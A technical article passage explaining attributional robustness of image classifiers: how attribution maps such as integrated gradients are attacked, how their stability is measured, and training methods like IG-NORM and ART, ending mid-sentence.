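# Attributional robustness training of neural networks

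## What is attributional robustness and how is it measured?

Attributional robustness training is a family of methods for training neural networks so that explanations of their predictions stay stable when the input changes by an amount too small to matter. These explanations are attribution maps, which give every input feature a score for how much it contributed to one prediction. For an image, the features are pixels, and people usually view the scores as a heatmap over the picture. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which take in pixel values, compute a score for each class, and predict the class with the highest score.

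The methods address a problem that Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) identified in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*. They altered images imperceptibly, without changing the predicted class, and obtained very different attribution maps. In their motivating example, a pathology classifier labels a tissue image malignant and its map points to one region, where a clinician might take a biopsy. If a second image looks identical and gets the same diagnosis, but its map points to a different region, the map is an unreliable guide for the biopsy even though the prediction is sound.

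### From input gradients to integrated gradients

The simplest map comes from the input gradient, the derivative of a class score with respect to each input feature. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear model, where the score is w·x + b and the size of each weight in w measures how much its pixel matters. Near any one image x, a linear function approximates a deep network's class score, and the weights of that function are the input gradient at x. Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of the gradient, kept the largest value across each pixel's colour channels, and called the result a saliency map. Computing the map takes one pass of backpropagation, which calculates derivatives by working from the network's output back to its input.

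The gradient can be zero for a feature that affects the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) illustrated this in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* with a network of one input and one ReLU, the standard building block of image networks, which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. The network computes f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, so a saliency map assigns zero attribution to the only feature, although moving that feature from 0 to 2 changed the output from 0 to 1.

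Their remedy, integrated gradients (IG), averages the gradient along a straight line instead of reading it at one point. The line runs from a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of any signal (for images, usually a black picture), to the actual input x. The score of feature i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where F is the network's output for the class and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the toy example the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so its average is ½. Multiplied by the distance of 2, that gives the feature a score of 1, which is exactly the change in the output. This is no accident of the example. IG always has the property called completeness:

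Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

The scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline. If the baseline's output is near zero, the scores therefore divide the prediction among the pixels. In practice, a sum approximates the integral, which takes 20 to 300 gradient computations per image according to Sundararajan and colleagues.

Paths other than the straight line also satisfy completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that, among methods that follow a single path, only the straight line always gives equal scores to two features that play the same role and have the same values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists later proofs that derive the same formula from other axioms, but cautions that each fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. The axioms explain why IG became the standard map in this literature, but they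 do not establish that its scores are right.

### A worst case under two constraints

A change to an input x usually counts as too small to matter if the changed input x̃ lies in a perturbation ball, the set of all inputs within a small distance ε of x. Most papers measure distance by the largest change to any single pixel. The constraint is then ‖x̃ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, which allows all pixels to move up or down by as much as ε at once.

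Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2020), in *FAR*, noted that researchers had not agreed on a definition of attributional robustness, though most formulas build on the idea that similar inputs should have similar maps. Their own version is representative. Write A(x) for the attribution map of x, and D for any measure of dissimilarity between two maps, scaled to run from 0 to 1. Then

robustness at x = 1 − max D[A(x̃), A(x)]

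where the maximum runs over every x̃ that meets two conditions: x̃ lies in the perturbation ball around x, and the network predicts the same class for x̃ as for x.

Without the first condition, any other picture of the same class would count as a counterexample. The second is needed because a map should change when the prediction does. The tutorial *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) makes this point, saying that a good map is insensitive to perturbations that leave the decision unchanged but changes markedly when an attack has flipped it. Attributional robustness therefore differs from adversarial robustness, which is the resistance of the predicted class to small chosen perturbations, and a network could have either one without the other.

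The definition concerns the worst x̃ in the ball, but nobody can find that point with certainty for a deep network. Researchers instead run an attack, which searches for a bad x̃, and report the worst one it finds. A weak attack therefore makes a network look more robust than it is.

### The two standard attacks

Ghorbani and colleagues wrote the attack that most later papers use as their test, the Iterative Feature Importance Attack (IFIA). It runs as follows.

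1. Compute the map of the clean image and scale its scores to sum to one. The scaling rules out a trivial success in which all the scores shrink or grow together.
2. Choose a dissimilarity to increase. In the top-k version this is minus the total score of the k pixels that ranked highest in the clean map, so the attack drains importance from them. The mass-center version increases the distance by which the map's center of mass has moved. A targeted version increases the total score inside a region that the attacker picks.
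3. Compute the gradient of that dissimilarity with respect to the pixels, and move every pixel by a fixed small step in the direction of its sign.
4. Clip the result so that no pixel is more than ε from its original value.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a set number of times. Of all the images produced along the way, return the one with the largest dissimilarity among those that keep the original predicted class.

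Step 3 uses the gradient of the map, which is itself built from gradients, so it involves second derivatives of the network. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces whose second derivatives are zero, so the search would have no gradient to follow. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore computed the steps on a copy of the network that replaces each ReLU with a smooth function called softplus, then tested the finished image on the original network.

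They ran the attack on 512 correctly classified photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, using a small classifier called SqueezeNet. The predicted class never changed, and the network's confidence barely moved. The top-k and mass-center versions did about equal measured damage, but the mass-center version produced the changes to the attribution maps that were most visible to a person. In one targeted run, the perturbation moved the map's focus from a trailer truck to a cloud above it. IG was the hardest of the three attribution methods to attack, but the attack still worked on it.

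As a control in the same experiment, Ghorbani and colleagues also moved each pixel up or down by ε at random. At ε = 8, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 255, the 1,000 highest-scored pixels before and after overlapped by less than 30% on average for all three methods. Some of the instability is therefore present without an adversary, though it was milder, since random noise left the overall shape of the maps largely unchanged.

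IFIA mostly wrecks a map. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can replace it with a map of their choosing. Their attack starts from the original image and changes the pixels by gradient descent to reduce

‖A(x̃) − T‖² + γ‖g(x̃) − g(x)‖²

Here T is the target map, g(x) is the vector of the network's outputs for all the classes, and γ sets the weight of the second term. The first term moves the map towards the target, and the second keeps the outputs close to their original values. After every step, the attack clamps the pixels to legal values. It also uses the softplus substitution, with a parameter β that controls how sharply the curve bends. Dombrowski and colleagues got slightly better results when they raised β from 10 to 100 during the run, so that the search began on a smooth function and ended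 on one very close to the real network. They again ran the final test on the original ReLU network.

For each of six attribution methods, including IG, they attacked 100 ImageNet photographs on VGG-16, a widely used classifier at the time, and took the target map from another randomly chosen photograph. The resulting maps closely matched their targets. No predicted class changed, and the typical change in the output vector was about 0.001. They reported comparable results on three other network designs. In the paper's best-known picture, the map of a perturbed photograph shows the words "this explanation was manipulated".

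This attack is stricter about the prediction than the definition above, because it tries to preserve every class output, not only the top one. Its loss contains no ε to limit the change to the input, but Dombrowski and colleagues checked afterwards, with image similarity measures and by eye, that the perturbed images stayed close to the originals.

### Why small changes can move the map so far

Both attacks work because of input curvature, which is how fast the input gradient changes as the input moves. The Hessian matrix H, the table of all second derivatives, measures this curvature. For a small perturbation δ, the gradient changes by roughly Hδ. In a linear model, H is zero and every input has the same gradient, so neither attack can work. In a strongly curved network, some directions make Hδ large even though δ is tiny. IFIA looks for such a direction, and the targeted attack looks for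 one in which Hδ also has a chosen pattern. For softplus networks, Dombrowski and colleagues bounded how much the gradient, scaled to length one, can change between two points on a surface of inputs that give the same output. The change is at most the largest curvature nearby times the distance between the points along the surface. The curvature is at most β times a constant that depends on the weights. A ReLU is the limit of a softplus as β goes to infinity, so a ReLU network has no finite bound of this kind. Its surfaces are flat facets joined at kinks, and a short step across a kink can abruptly change the gradient's direction. IG has the same problem because it averages gradients, although the averaging may be why it held up best.

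Attributions are more fragile when the input has more pixels. Ghorbani and colleagues illustrated this with a one-unit model, S = q(w·x), where q is a smooth nonlinear function. If each pixel moves by ε in the direction of the sign of its weight, the relative change in the gradient is proportional to ε times the sum of the absolute weights. For a weight vector of length one spread evenly over d inputs, that sum is √d, which is 28 for a 28 by 28 grey image and about 388 for a 224 by 224 colour image. In this model, however, all the attribution scores change by the same factor, so their order stays the same. Changing the order requires a network with more than one unit. Consistent with this argument, the attribution maps of small CIFAR-10 images were harder to attack than those of ImageNet photographs.

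Curvature alone does not explain how a perturbation can change the map without changing the prediction. In the one-unit model this was impossible, since the same perturbation shifts both. For a deeper network, Ghorbani and colleagues measured the angle between the direction that changes the map fastest and the direction that changes the class score fastest on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The two directions were largely orthogonal, so an attacker can change the map while barely changing the class score.

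They also argued that a saliency map correctly shows how sensitive the network is at one exact input, both before and after the attack. The two maps differ because the network's sensitivity differs at the two inputs. The case for training rests on this view, which implies that the network needs repair rather than the saliency method.

### Two ways to compare maps

Papers in this field usually report two numbers for how much of a map survives an attack. Top-k intersection is the share of the k highest-scored features that are still among the top k afterwards. Typical values of k are 100 for small images and 1,000 for larger ones. Kendall's rank correlation looks at the order of all the features. It takes every pair of features and asks whether the one that scored higher before the attack still scores higher after it. With C pairs in the same order, R pairs reversed and n features, and no ties,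 the coefficient is

τ = (C − R) / (n(n − 1)/2)

It runs from −1 for a fully reversed order to 1 for an identical one, and two unrelated orders give about 0.

A map with four features is enough to see how the two measures differ.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Kendall | Top-2 intersection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original map | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | | |
| Features 1 and 2 swap | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 100% |
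| Features 2 and 3 swap | 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0.67 | 50% |

Four features form six pairs. Each swap reverses one pair and leaves the other five in order, so Kendall's correlation is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67 both times. Features 1 and 2 are the top two in the original map. The first swap only changes their order, so the top-2 intersection stays at 100%. The second swap replaces feature 2 with feature 3 in the top two, so the intersection drops to 50%. Kendall's correlation weights every pair equally, wherever it is in the ranking, while top-k intersection changes only when a feature enters or leaves the top k.

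The two measures can differ widely on real images. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2019) includes a photograph of a windflower for which an attack on an ordinarily trained network left only 0.1% of the top 1,000 pixels in place, while Kendall's correlation was still 0.26. The same paper helped establish the practice of reporting Kendall's coefficient. Ghorbani and colleagues had used Spearman's, another rank correlation, but Chen and colleagues found that on two of their datasets it was often too high for maps that looked clearly different. Both measures now in use also have weaknesses, and neither shows whether the original map was correct.

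### Training as a search and an update

The training methods take their form from adversarial training, the standard way to make predictions resist attack. Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights θ to reduce a loss ℓ, which is high when the network classifies its training examples badly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced each training input by the worst input in its perturbation ball:

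minimize over θ the average of max ℓ(x̃, y; θ)

where y is the correct class and the maximum runs over the x̃ in the ball around x. The inner maximum is an attack on the current network and the outer minimum is training against that attack. For the inner part they used projected gradient descent, which moves the pixels by small signed steps to raise the loss and pulls the result back into the ball whenever it leaves. IFIA has the same skeleton, with map dissimilarity in place of the loss. Success shows up as adversarial accuracy, the share of inputs a network still classifies correctly after an attack designed to cause errors. In 2017 the best networks of Mądry and colleagues reached over 89% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 46% on CIFAR-10, against the strongest attacks they tried.

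Nothing in that objective mentions attribution maps. Ivankay and colleagues wrote down two general ways to add them. The first leaves the classification loss on clean inputs and appends a penalty for the worst change in the map:

minimize over θ the average of { ℓ(x, y; θ) + λ · max D[A(x̃), A(x)] }

The second puts both terms inside the search, so that a single perturbed input has to be bad for the prediction and the map together:

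minimize over θ the average of max { ℓ(x̃, y; θ) + λ · D[A(x̃), A(x)] }

The weight λ sets how heavily training penalizes an unstable attribution map. When λ = 0, the second form is plain adversarial training. In the first form, Ivankay and colleagues use IFIA for the inner search and stop it once the predicted class changes, in keeping with the definition of attributional robustness. In the second, they drop this stopping condition because the search is also meant to find wrong predictions.

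Either way, training alternates between two steps for each batch of images. The attack step holds the weights fixed and changes the pixels to maximize the inner term. The gradient step holds those perturbed images fixed and changes the weights to reduce the whole loss. Both steps differentiate a map that already consists of derivatives, so every update needs the second derivatives that complicate IFIA. D must also be smooth, which rules out the two measures used for testing, because rank order changes in jumps and has zero gradient between them. Training therefore reduces a smooth substitute for the measures reported in tests.

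*Manifold Integrated Gradients* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2024) sorts the common defenses into adversarial training, objectives that keep the maps of clean and perturbed inputs similar, and hybrids of the two. Some methods skip the inner search and reduce input curvature directly. Most published losses keep the search and differ mainly in which map they use for A and how they measure the distance D.

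## How does training penalize changes in integrated gradients?

In Robust Attribution Regularization, Chen and colleagues penalized unstable maps by means of IG itself, with two changes to the usual recipe. Their path runs from the clean image x to the perturbed image x̃, where an ordinary IG map starts from a black picture. And the function they integrate is the classification loss ℓ, not a class score. For a training image with correct class y, the score of pixel i is

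IGᵢ(x, x̃) = (x̃ᵢ − xᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂ℓ(x + α(x̃ − x), y)/∂xᵢ dα

and completeness takes the form

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x, x̃) = ℓ(x̃, y) − ℓ(x, y)

The scores therefore divide the change in the loss among the pixels. If perturbing two pixels raises the loss by 0.4, one pixel might have a score of +0.7 and the other −0.3.

The training objective adds the size of these scores, at the worst point in the perturbation ball, to the ordinary loss:

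minimize over θ the average of { ℓ(x, y; θ) + λ · max s(IG(x, x̃)) }

Here s is a size function, which turns the list of scores into one number, and λ is again the weight of the penalty. The general version also allows curved paths, and scores for hidden-layer units instead of pixels. Chen and colleagues used only straight paths and pixel scores in their experiments.

### What the penalty measures

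In their conference talk, Chen and colleagues described the goal as a model that gets similar attributions for all perturbed images around a training image. Taken literally, that calls for a comparison of two ordinary maps that start from the same fixed baseline b:

‖IG(b, x̃) − IG(b, x)‖₁

where ‖·‖₁ is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, a paper that shares three authors with Robust Attribution Regularization, wrote down this expression and then replaced it with ‖IG(x, x̃)‖₁, on the grounds that the two are intuitively not too different. Ivankay and colleagues arrived at the same formula by placing the baseline of both maps at x. The clean map is then zero everywhere, and the distance between the maps is just the size of the perturbed one.

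In a linear model the replacement is exact, because moving pixel i changes its score by its weight times the distance it moved, whatever the baseline. In a deep network completeness still makes the totals agree, but the individual scores can differ completely. For example, a small ReLU network can compute F(x₁, x₂) = min(1, 2·max(x₁, x₂)). With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 0.99), x₁ is the larger feature along the whole path, so IG gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0. At (0.99, 1) the scores are reversed. The penalty between these two inputs is zero, because F equals 1 everywhere on the line between them and its gradient there is zero. The penalty covers only this short segment between x and x̃, while the gradients that reverse the scores lie in the half of each path nearer the baseline. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues, 2020) describes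 the same geometry as two nearby points on either side of a ridge, whose paths from the baseline can be very different.

Using the loss instead of a class score further weakens the connection between the penalty and the stability of class-score maps. Chalasani and colleagues argued that this choice hardly matters in a one-layer model, where the score and the loss are both functions of the same weighted sum. But in a deep network, the gradient of the usual classification loss is close to zero wherever the network is almost certain of the correct class, no matter how steeply the class scores change. A confident network can therefore have a small penalty even though an attacker can change its class-score maps.

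### IG-NORM and IG-SUM-NORM

Chen and colleagues tested two choices of s. IG-NORM uses the L1 norm:

minimize over θ the average of { ℓ(x, y; θ) + λ · max ‖IG(x, x̃)‖₁ }

IG-SUM-NORM uses the plain sum of the scores plus β times their L1 norm, with λ set to 1. By completeness, the clean loss plus the sum of the scores is the loss at x̃, so the objective simplifies to

minimize over θ the average of max { ℓ(x̃, y; θ) + β · ‖IG(x, x̃)‖₁ }

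IG-SUM-NORM therefore includes adversarial training, while IG-NORM keeps the classification loss on clean images.

Chen and colleagues used projected gradient descent for the attack step, starting from a random point in the ball, and approximated the integral with a sum over m equal segments of the path. On MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, they let each pixel change by up to 0.3. The attack took 40 steps of size 0.01 and used 10 segments, while the gradient step, which updates the weights, used 50 segments. They used fewer segments in the attack because it takes up most of the training time.

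Unlike IFIA, this search does not require the predicted class to stay the same, so training may penalize a map at a point that the network misclassifies. This is stricter than the definition of attributional robustness, which allows a map to change when the prediction changes.

The weights λ and β need tuning because training does not converge if they are too large, and the attribution maps gain little stability if they are too small. Chen and colleagues tried 1, 0.1 and 0.01 and kept the value that gave the most robust attributions.

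### Older training methods as special cases

Suppose s is the plain sum and λ = 1. Completeness then turns the objective into

ℓ(x, y) + max [ℓ(x̃, y) − ℓ(x, y)] = max ℓ(x̃, y)

because the clean loss does not depend on x̃ and cancels. The right-hand side is the adversarial training objective of Mądry and colleagues. The derivation works for any path and any layer, since completeness does too. It explains why adversarial training has some effect on attribution maps, and also why the effect may be weak. The sum stays small when large positive and negative scores cancel, so the loss can hold steady while the attributions change a great deal. The L1 norm does not allow such cancellation.

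An intermediate case treats the loss itself as the hidden layer. This layer has a single unit whose score is the whole change in the loss, so the L1 norm is the absolute value of that change. The objective becomes ℓ(x, y) + max |ℓ(x̃, y) − ℓ(x, y)|. It is always at least as large as the adversarial loss, and is larger only if the loss can fall more within the ball than it can rise.

A cruder approximation of the integral leads to a different family of methods. With a single segment, the only gradient in the sum is the one at x, and

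IGᵢ(x, x̃) ≈ (x̃ᵢ − xᵢ) × ∂ℓ(x, y)/∂xᵢ

If s is the L1 norm and each pixel can move by at most ε, the worst perturbation moves every pixel by the full ε. The penalty is then λε‖∇ₓℓ(x, y)‖₁, which is λε times the size of the loss gradient at the clean image and can be computed without an attack step. This is input-gradient regularization, which Drucker and LeCun proposed in 1992 to help networks generalize. Balls of other shapes give other norms of the gradient. For a Euclidean ball, for example, squaring the L1 norm in the penalty leads to the sum of the squared gradients.

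The one-segment case also shows that when the ball is small, the full penalty mostly shrinks the loss gradient. Curvature, which attribution attacks exploit, affects the penalty only through the later segments, where the gradient differs from the one at x. For example, no attack can change the saliency map of a purely linear model, but the model's IG-NORM penalty is zero only if all its weights are zero.

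Chen and colleagues also gave a distributional version of the objective, in which the adversary shifts the whole data distribution P to another distribution Q instead of moving each image within a fixed ball. It can move some images far and others hardly at all, as long as the average movement, measured by a function c, stays within a limit ρ. (The smallest average movement that turns one distribution into another is their Wasserstein distance.) The penalty is the largest average value of s(IG(x, x̃)) that such a shift can produce. A duality theorem reduces the search over distributions to a separate search for each image. If a weight γ on movement replaces the limit, the penalty equals the average over images of max { s(IG(x, x̃)) − γ·c(x, x̃) }. Another theorem shows that for every positive ρ there is some γ for which solutions of the weighted problem also solve the original one. With s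 as the sum and λ = 1, the distributional objective reduces to an existing method for robust predictions by Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi. Because the weighted problem is so similar to the ball version, Chen and colleagues used only the ball version from then on. An anonymous reviewer of the paper for NeurIPS 2019 called this part of the theory "gratuitous", since the experiments never use it.

### Why both objectives coincide in a one-layer model

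In the simplest models, penalizing the sum of the IG scores trains the same network as penalizing their L1 norm, even though the sum allows cancellation and the L1 norm does not. A two-feature example is enough to see why. Suppose the loss is f = 3x₁ − 3x₂ and both features increase by 0.1. The gradient is (3, −3) everywhere, so the IG scores are (0.3, −0.3). For this particular shift, their sum is 0 and their L1 norm is 0.6.

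Training, however, uses the worst shift in the ball. With ε = 0.1, the shift that maximizes the sum is (0.1, −0.1), which produces scores of (0.3, 0.3) and a sum of 0.6. The maximum L1 norm over the ball is also 0.6, so the two penalties are equal. For any linear function with weights w, both equal ε‖w‖₁, because an adversary can choose the sign of each feature's shift so that the scores don't cancel.

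Chen and colleagues proved this for all one-layer models whose loss has the form g(−y w·x), where y is +1 or −1 and g is differentiable, convex and never decreasing. Logistic regression is one example. With λ = 1 and a ball that limits each feature's change to ε, IG-NORM and adversarial training both reduce to

g(−y w·x + ε‖w‖₁)

The proof starts from a closed formula for IG in these models. Each feature receives a share of the change in the loss, in proportion to its contribution to the change in w·x. The L1 norm is therefore the product of two factors:

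- the steepness of g between the clean and the perturbed input, which is greatest when the perturbation pushes the loss as high as possible, because g is convex
- the sum of |wᵢ(x̃ᵢ − xᵢ)| over the features, which is greatest when every feature moves by the full ε

Moving each feature by ε in its harmful direction maximizes both factors at once. This shift also maximizes the loss, and all its scores are positive, so their sum equals their L1 norm. The resulting formula is a version of soft-margin training, a classic way of fitting linear classifiers that requires examples to lie on the correct side of the boundary by a margin.

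Chalasani and colleagues proved the same equivalence. They also showed that, in one-layer models, adversarial training tends to push the weights of features only weakly related to the class towards zero. Since the IG scores in these models are proportional to the weights, the IG maps become sparser as well as more stable.

In a deep network, the gradient changes inside the ball, so the argument fails. Replace the linear loss with ℓ = 30x₁² − 30x₂² and start from (0, 0). A shift of (0.1, 0.1) again gives scores of (0.3, −0.3), with a sum of 0 and an L1 norm of 0.6. No choice of signs for the shift makes both scores positive, because moving x₂ in either direction lowers the loss. The largest sum in the ball is 0.3, which the adversary reaches by moving only x₁. Adversarial training would therefore penalize a change of 0.3, while IG-NORM would penalize a change of 0.6. In a very small ball,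 the two penalties usually still agree closely because a smooth loss is nearly linear there. The gap comes from curvature and larger values of ε.

Some experimental evidence suggests that the gap matters. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on three image datasets. Adversarial training made the maps more stable under random noise, but it worsened their relative output stability, a score that divides the change in a map by the change in the class outputs. Lower scores are better. For IG maps on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, the score rose from 7.26 to 9.19. It rose much less on the other two datasets. Bhusal and colleagues concluded that keeping the prediction steady does not guarantee a smoothly varying gradient. The score is hard to interpret on its own, though, because adversarial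 training is meant to make the outputs change less, which raises the score even if the map changes no more than before.

### A penalty that stayed large

Chen and colleagues reported that both losses produced much more stable attribution maps on all four datasets, but that the penalty remained large after training. When IG-NORM training stopped on MNIST, the classification loss was typically about 1, while ‖IG(x, x̃)‖₁ was still between 10 and 20. Since λ was 1, the penalty made up more than nine tenths of the total objective. In the paper's discussion, they gave a higher typical range for the remaining penalty, from tens to hundreds.

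They offered two explanations. First, the second derivatives that training requires may be numerically unstable in deep networks. They supported this by observing that gradient descent followed very unstable trajectories as networks got deeper. Second, the network architecture may be inherently unsuited to robust attributions. They gave no evidence for this, and a reviewer asked whether "architecture" meant neural networks in general or only the networks in the paper. The published version does not clarify which they meant.

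Part of the penalty may also be unavoidable. The penalty is zero only if the loss is constant throughout the ball, and nobody has shown how close to zero it can get in a network that still classifies well. A large final value therefore does not necessarily mean that optimization failed.

The results for different numbers of segments, m, are more direct evidence of a problem. On MNIST, Chen and colleagues trained IG-NORM networks with m in the gradient step set to 10, 20 and so on up to 100. The share of the top 100 pixels that remained in the top 100 after an attack was 71% at m = 50, 64% at m = 60 and 60% at m = 100, although more segments approximate the integral better and so should improve the results or leave them level. Jumps of this size between neighbouring settings look more like variation between training runs than an effect of m. The paper's main results use the figures for m =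 50, so the IG-NORM result reported there for MNIST is the best of ten.

Others had similar difficulties. Wang and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with the released code and found that IG-NORM was sensitive to the random initial weights and converged much more slowly than the alternatives. They reported the best of their attempts, which gave the most robust maps in their comparison but took much longer to train and greatly reduced accuracy. Ivankay and colleagues, whose own losses also need second derivatives, described those derivatives as highly irregular and hard to optimize. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) list the method among explicit curvature penalties that "do not easily scale", and try to achieve the same stability through the choice of learning rate instead.

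### What the reviewers doubted

All three reviewers whose reviews of Chen and colleagues' paper were published asked how useful a stable attribution map is. One used the pathology example to ask whether a doctor should now trust the attributions of a network trained to be insensitive to small perturbations. The reviewer could not tell whether the method addressed a central problem or was "a surface-level fix to a deeper rooted problem with attribution".

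Another argued that the reported measures were bound to improve because the training constrains what they measure. This seems slightly too strong. Some improvement was likely but not guaranteed, because training penalizes the size of loss attributions between two nearby inputs, whereas the tests compare the rankings in two complete maps. For the function min(1, 2·max(x₁, x₂)), for example, the loss attributions can be zero while the ranking reverses.

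The same reviewer asked for a harder test, a network whose maps are robust but completely wrong, and the meta-review endorsed the request. In principle, a network that gives the same output for every input meets this description, because its maps are perfectly stable but explain nothing. The classification loss rules out that extreme, but no term in the objective checks whether a map identifies the features the network relies on. Chen and colleagues accept in the published paper that a robust attribution need not be correct, and defend their aim more narrowly by arguing that a model with brittle attributions can never be trusted.

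The third reviewer doubted that a gain of 0.02 in the scores made a model more interpretable to a person looking at the maps. Chen and colleagues answered with example pictures, in which they found that the maps of their trained networks matched human perception much better. They did not test this with human subjects, and the paper includes no example of a network with robust but wrong maps.

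## Why would gradients that resemble the image be harder to manipulate?

Both losses of Chen and colleagues penalize changes around a training image without specifying what its attribution map should look like. A different approach trains the input gradient to align with the image itself. An imperceptible perturbation barely changes the image, so a gradient that points in the same direction as the image should barely change direction either. Singh, Kumari and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into a loss called ART (attributional robustness training) in *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment*.

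### Image-like gradients in robust networks

The idea comes from a side effect of adversarial training. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) reported that in adversarially trained networks, the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels lines up with edges and other features that people notice, while in ordinary networks it looks like noise. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, also found the effect under randomized smoothing, which makes predictions robust by classifying many noisy copies of an input and taking the most common answer. However, *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) found meaningful-looking gradients only in moderately robust networks, not in weakly or excessively robust ones.

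Researchers have only partly explained the effect. In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) studied two-layer ReLU networks under an objective that matches adversarial training for certain losses. They proved that, in the limit where the dataset and network grow while ε and the weight penalty shrink at suitable rates, training selects, among the most accurate classifiers, the one that minimizes the average L1 norm of the gradient plus a measure of complexity. L1 penalties tend to set many entries to zero, so the theorem helps explain why the saliency maps are sparse. It does not explain why they would look like the image, and most photographs are not sparse.

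"Resemble" is also a loose word here. For a photograph of a white plate on a dark table, a gradient that traces the plate's edge is large along the rim and small across the middle, although the middle is just as bright. A person would probably say that this gradient resembles the photograph. ART has a stricter requirement, that the gradient and the image point in similar directions when treated as lists of numbers, and this gradient may not meet it.

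### Alignment and distance to the decision boundary

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, gave the observation a mathematical form. They began with a linear classifier for two classes, which computes w·x and predicts a class from its sign. The gradient is w at every input. The decision boundary is the set of points where the prediction flips, and the distance from x to this boundary is

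|w·x| / ‖w‖ = ‖x‖ · |cos δ|

where δ is the angle between the image and the gradient. For x = (3, 4), a classifier with w = (1, 0) has its boundary at distance 3. With w = (0.6, 0.8), which points the same way as x, the distance is 5, the largest possible. Etmann and colleagues call the corresponding quantity for any network its alignment, α(x) = |x·g(x)| / ‖g(x)‖, where g(x) is the gradient of the predicted class's score.

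In a deep network the equality becomes an inequality. Let g† be the gradient of the difference between the predicted class's score and that of its closest rival, and let β† be the part of this difference that comes from the network's bias terms (the constants added in each layer). Etmann and colleagues estimated the distance to the boundary by treating the network as linear around x, and proved that

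estimated distance ≤ α(x) + ‖x‖ · ‖ĝ† − ĝ‖ + |β†| / ‖g†‖

where the hats mean that the gradients are scaled to length one. Singh and colleagues cite this result as if the alignment alone were the upper bound, which leaves out the last two terms. Even with those terms, the inequality gives limited support to ART. It implies that a network with distant boundaries has high alignment, unless the correction terms are large. It does not imply the reverse, and it concerns changes in the prediction, not in the map.

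Etmann and colleagues tested the relationship on 16 MNIST networks and on versions of a larger ImageNet classifier, which they made robust to different degrees with input-gradient regularization. The median alignment rose with the median distance to the boundary on ImageNet, while on MNIST it rose and then levelled off. For individual images, alignment and distance were closely correlated on MNIST but not visibly correlated on ImageNet. Etmann and colleagues attributed this difference to how far each network departs from a linear model.

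In the ImageNet result, the median of x·ĝ was about zero, so for roughly half the images the gradient pointed partly against the image. Alignment ignores the sign because it takes the absolute value. Etmann and colleagues also sketched a penalty that would increase alignment directly, λ(‖x‖²‖g‖² − (x·g)²), and it too is zero whether the gradient points along the image or exactly against it. ART counts only the positive direction as aligned, a stricter condition than the robust ImageNet networks met.

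### The bound

Singh and colleagues supplied the missing step from alignment to stable maps. From here on, g(x) is the input gradient of the correct class's score. They added and subtracted the two images:

g(x̃) − g(x) = [g(x̃) − x̃] − [g(x) − x] + [x̃ − x]

By the triangle inequality, the length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths. Each of the first two brackets is no longer than the largest gap between gradient and image anywhere in the perturbation ball, and the third is no longer than ε. Therefore

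max ‖g(x̃) − g(x)‖ ≤ 2 · max ‖g(x̃) − x̃‖ + ε

If the gradient stays close to the image throughout the ball, it cannot change much. (In this formula ε is the greatest length of a perturbation in whichever norm measures the gradients. In the Euclidean norm, changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a length of about 1.7.)

The same algebra works for any target that changes slowly. If t(x) replaces the image, the last term becomes the largest change in t. With t = 0, the bound is twice the largest gradient, and training could lower it by shrinking all the gradients. The inequality therefore gives no reason to prefer the image as a target. The case for the image is empirical. Robust networks already have somewhat image-like gradients, so a network can presumably have them and still classify well.

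### The loss and the algorithm

ART does not minimize this bound directly. It uses a triplet loss, a type of loss that pulls one item towards an anchor and pushes another away from it. The anchor is the image. The item to pull closer is g_y, the gradient for the correct class y, and the item to push away is g_r, the gradient for the runner-up, which is the wrong class with the highest score. The distance is the cosine distance, d(g, x) = 1 − cos(g, x), which is 0 for vectors in the same direction, 1 for perpendicular vectors and 2 for opposite ones. The loss is

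L_attr(x, y) = log(1 + exp[d(g_y, x) − d(g_r, x)])

When both gradients are equally close to the image, the loss is log 2 (about 0.69). It falls to 0.31 if the correct-class gradient points along the image and the runner-up's is perpendicular to it, and to its minimum of 0.13 if the runner-up's points opposite to the image. This is a "soft-margin" loss because it keeps decreasing smoothly as the gap between the two distances grows, instead of stopping at a set gap.

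The published version of the paper by Singh and colleagues gives the full objective as

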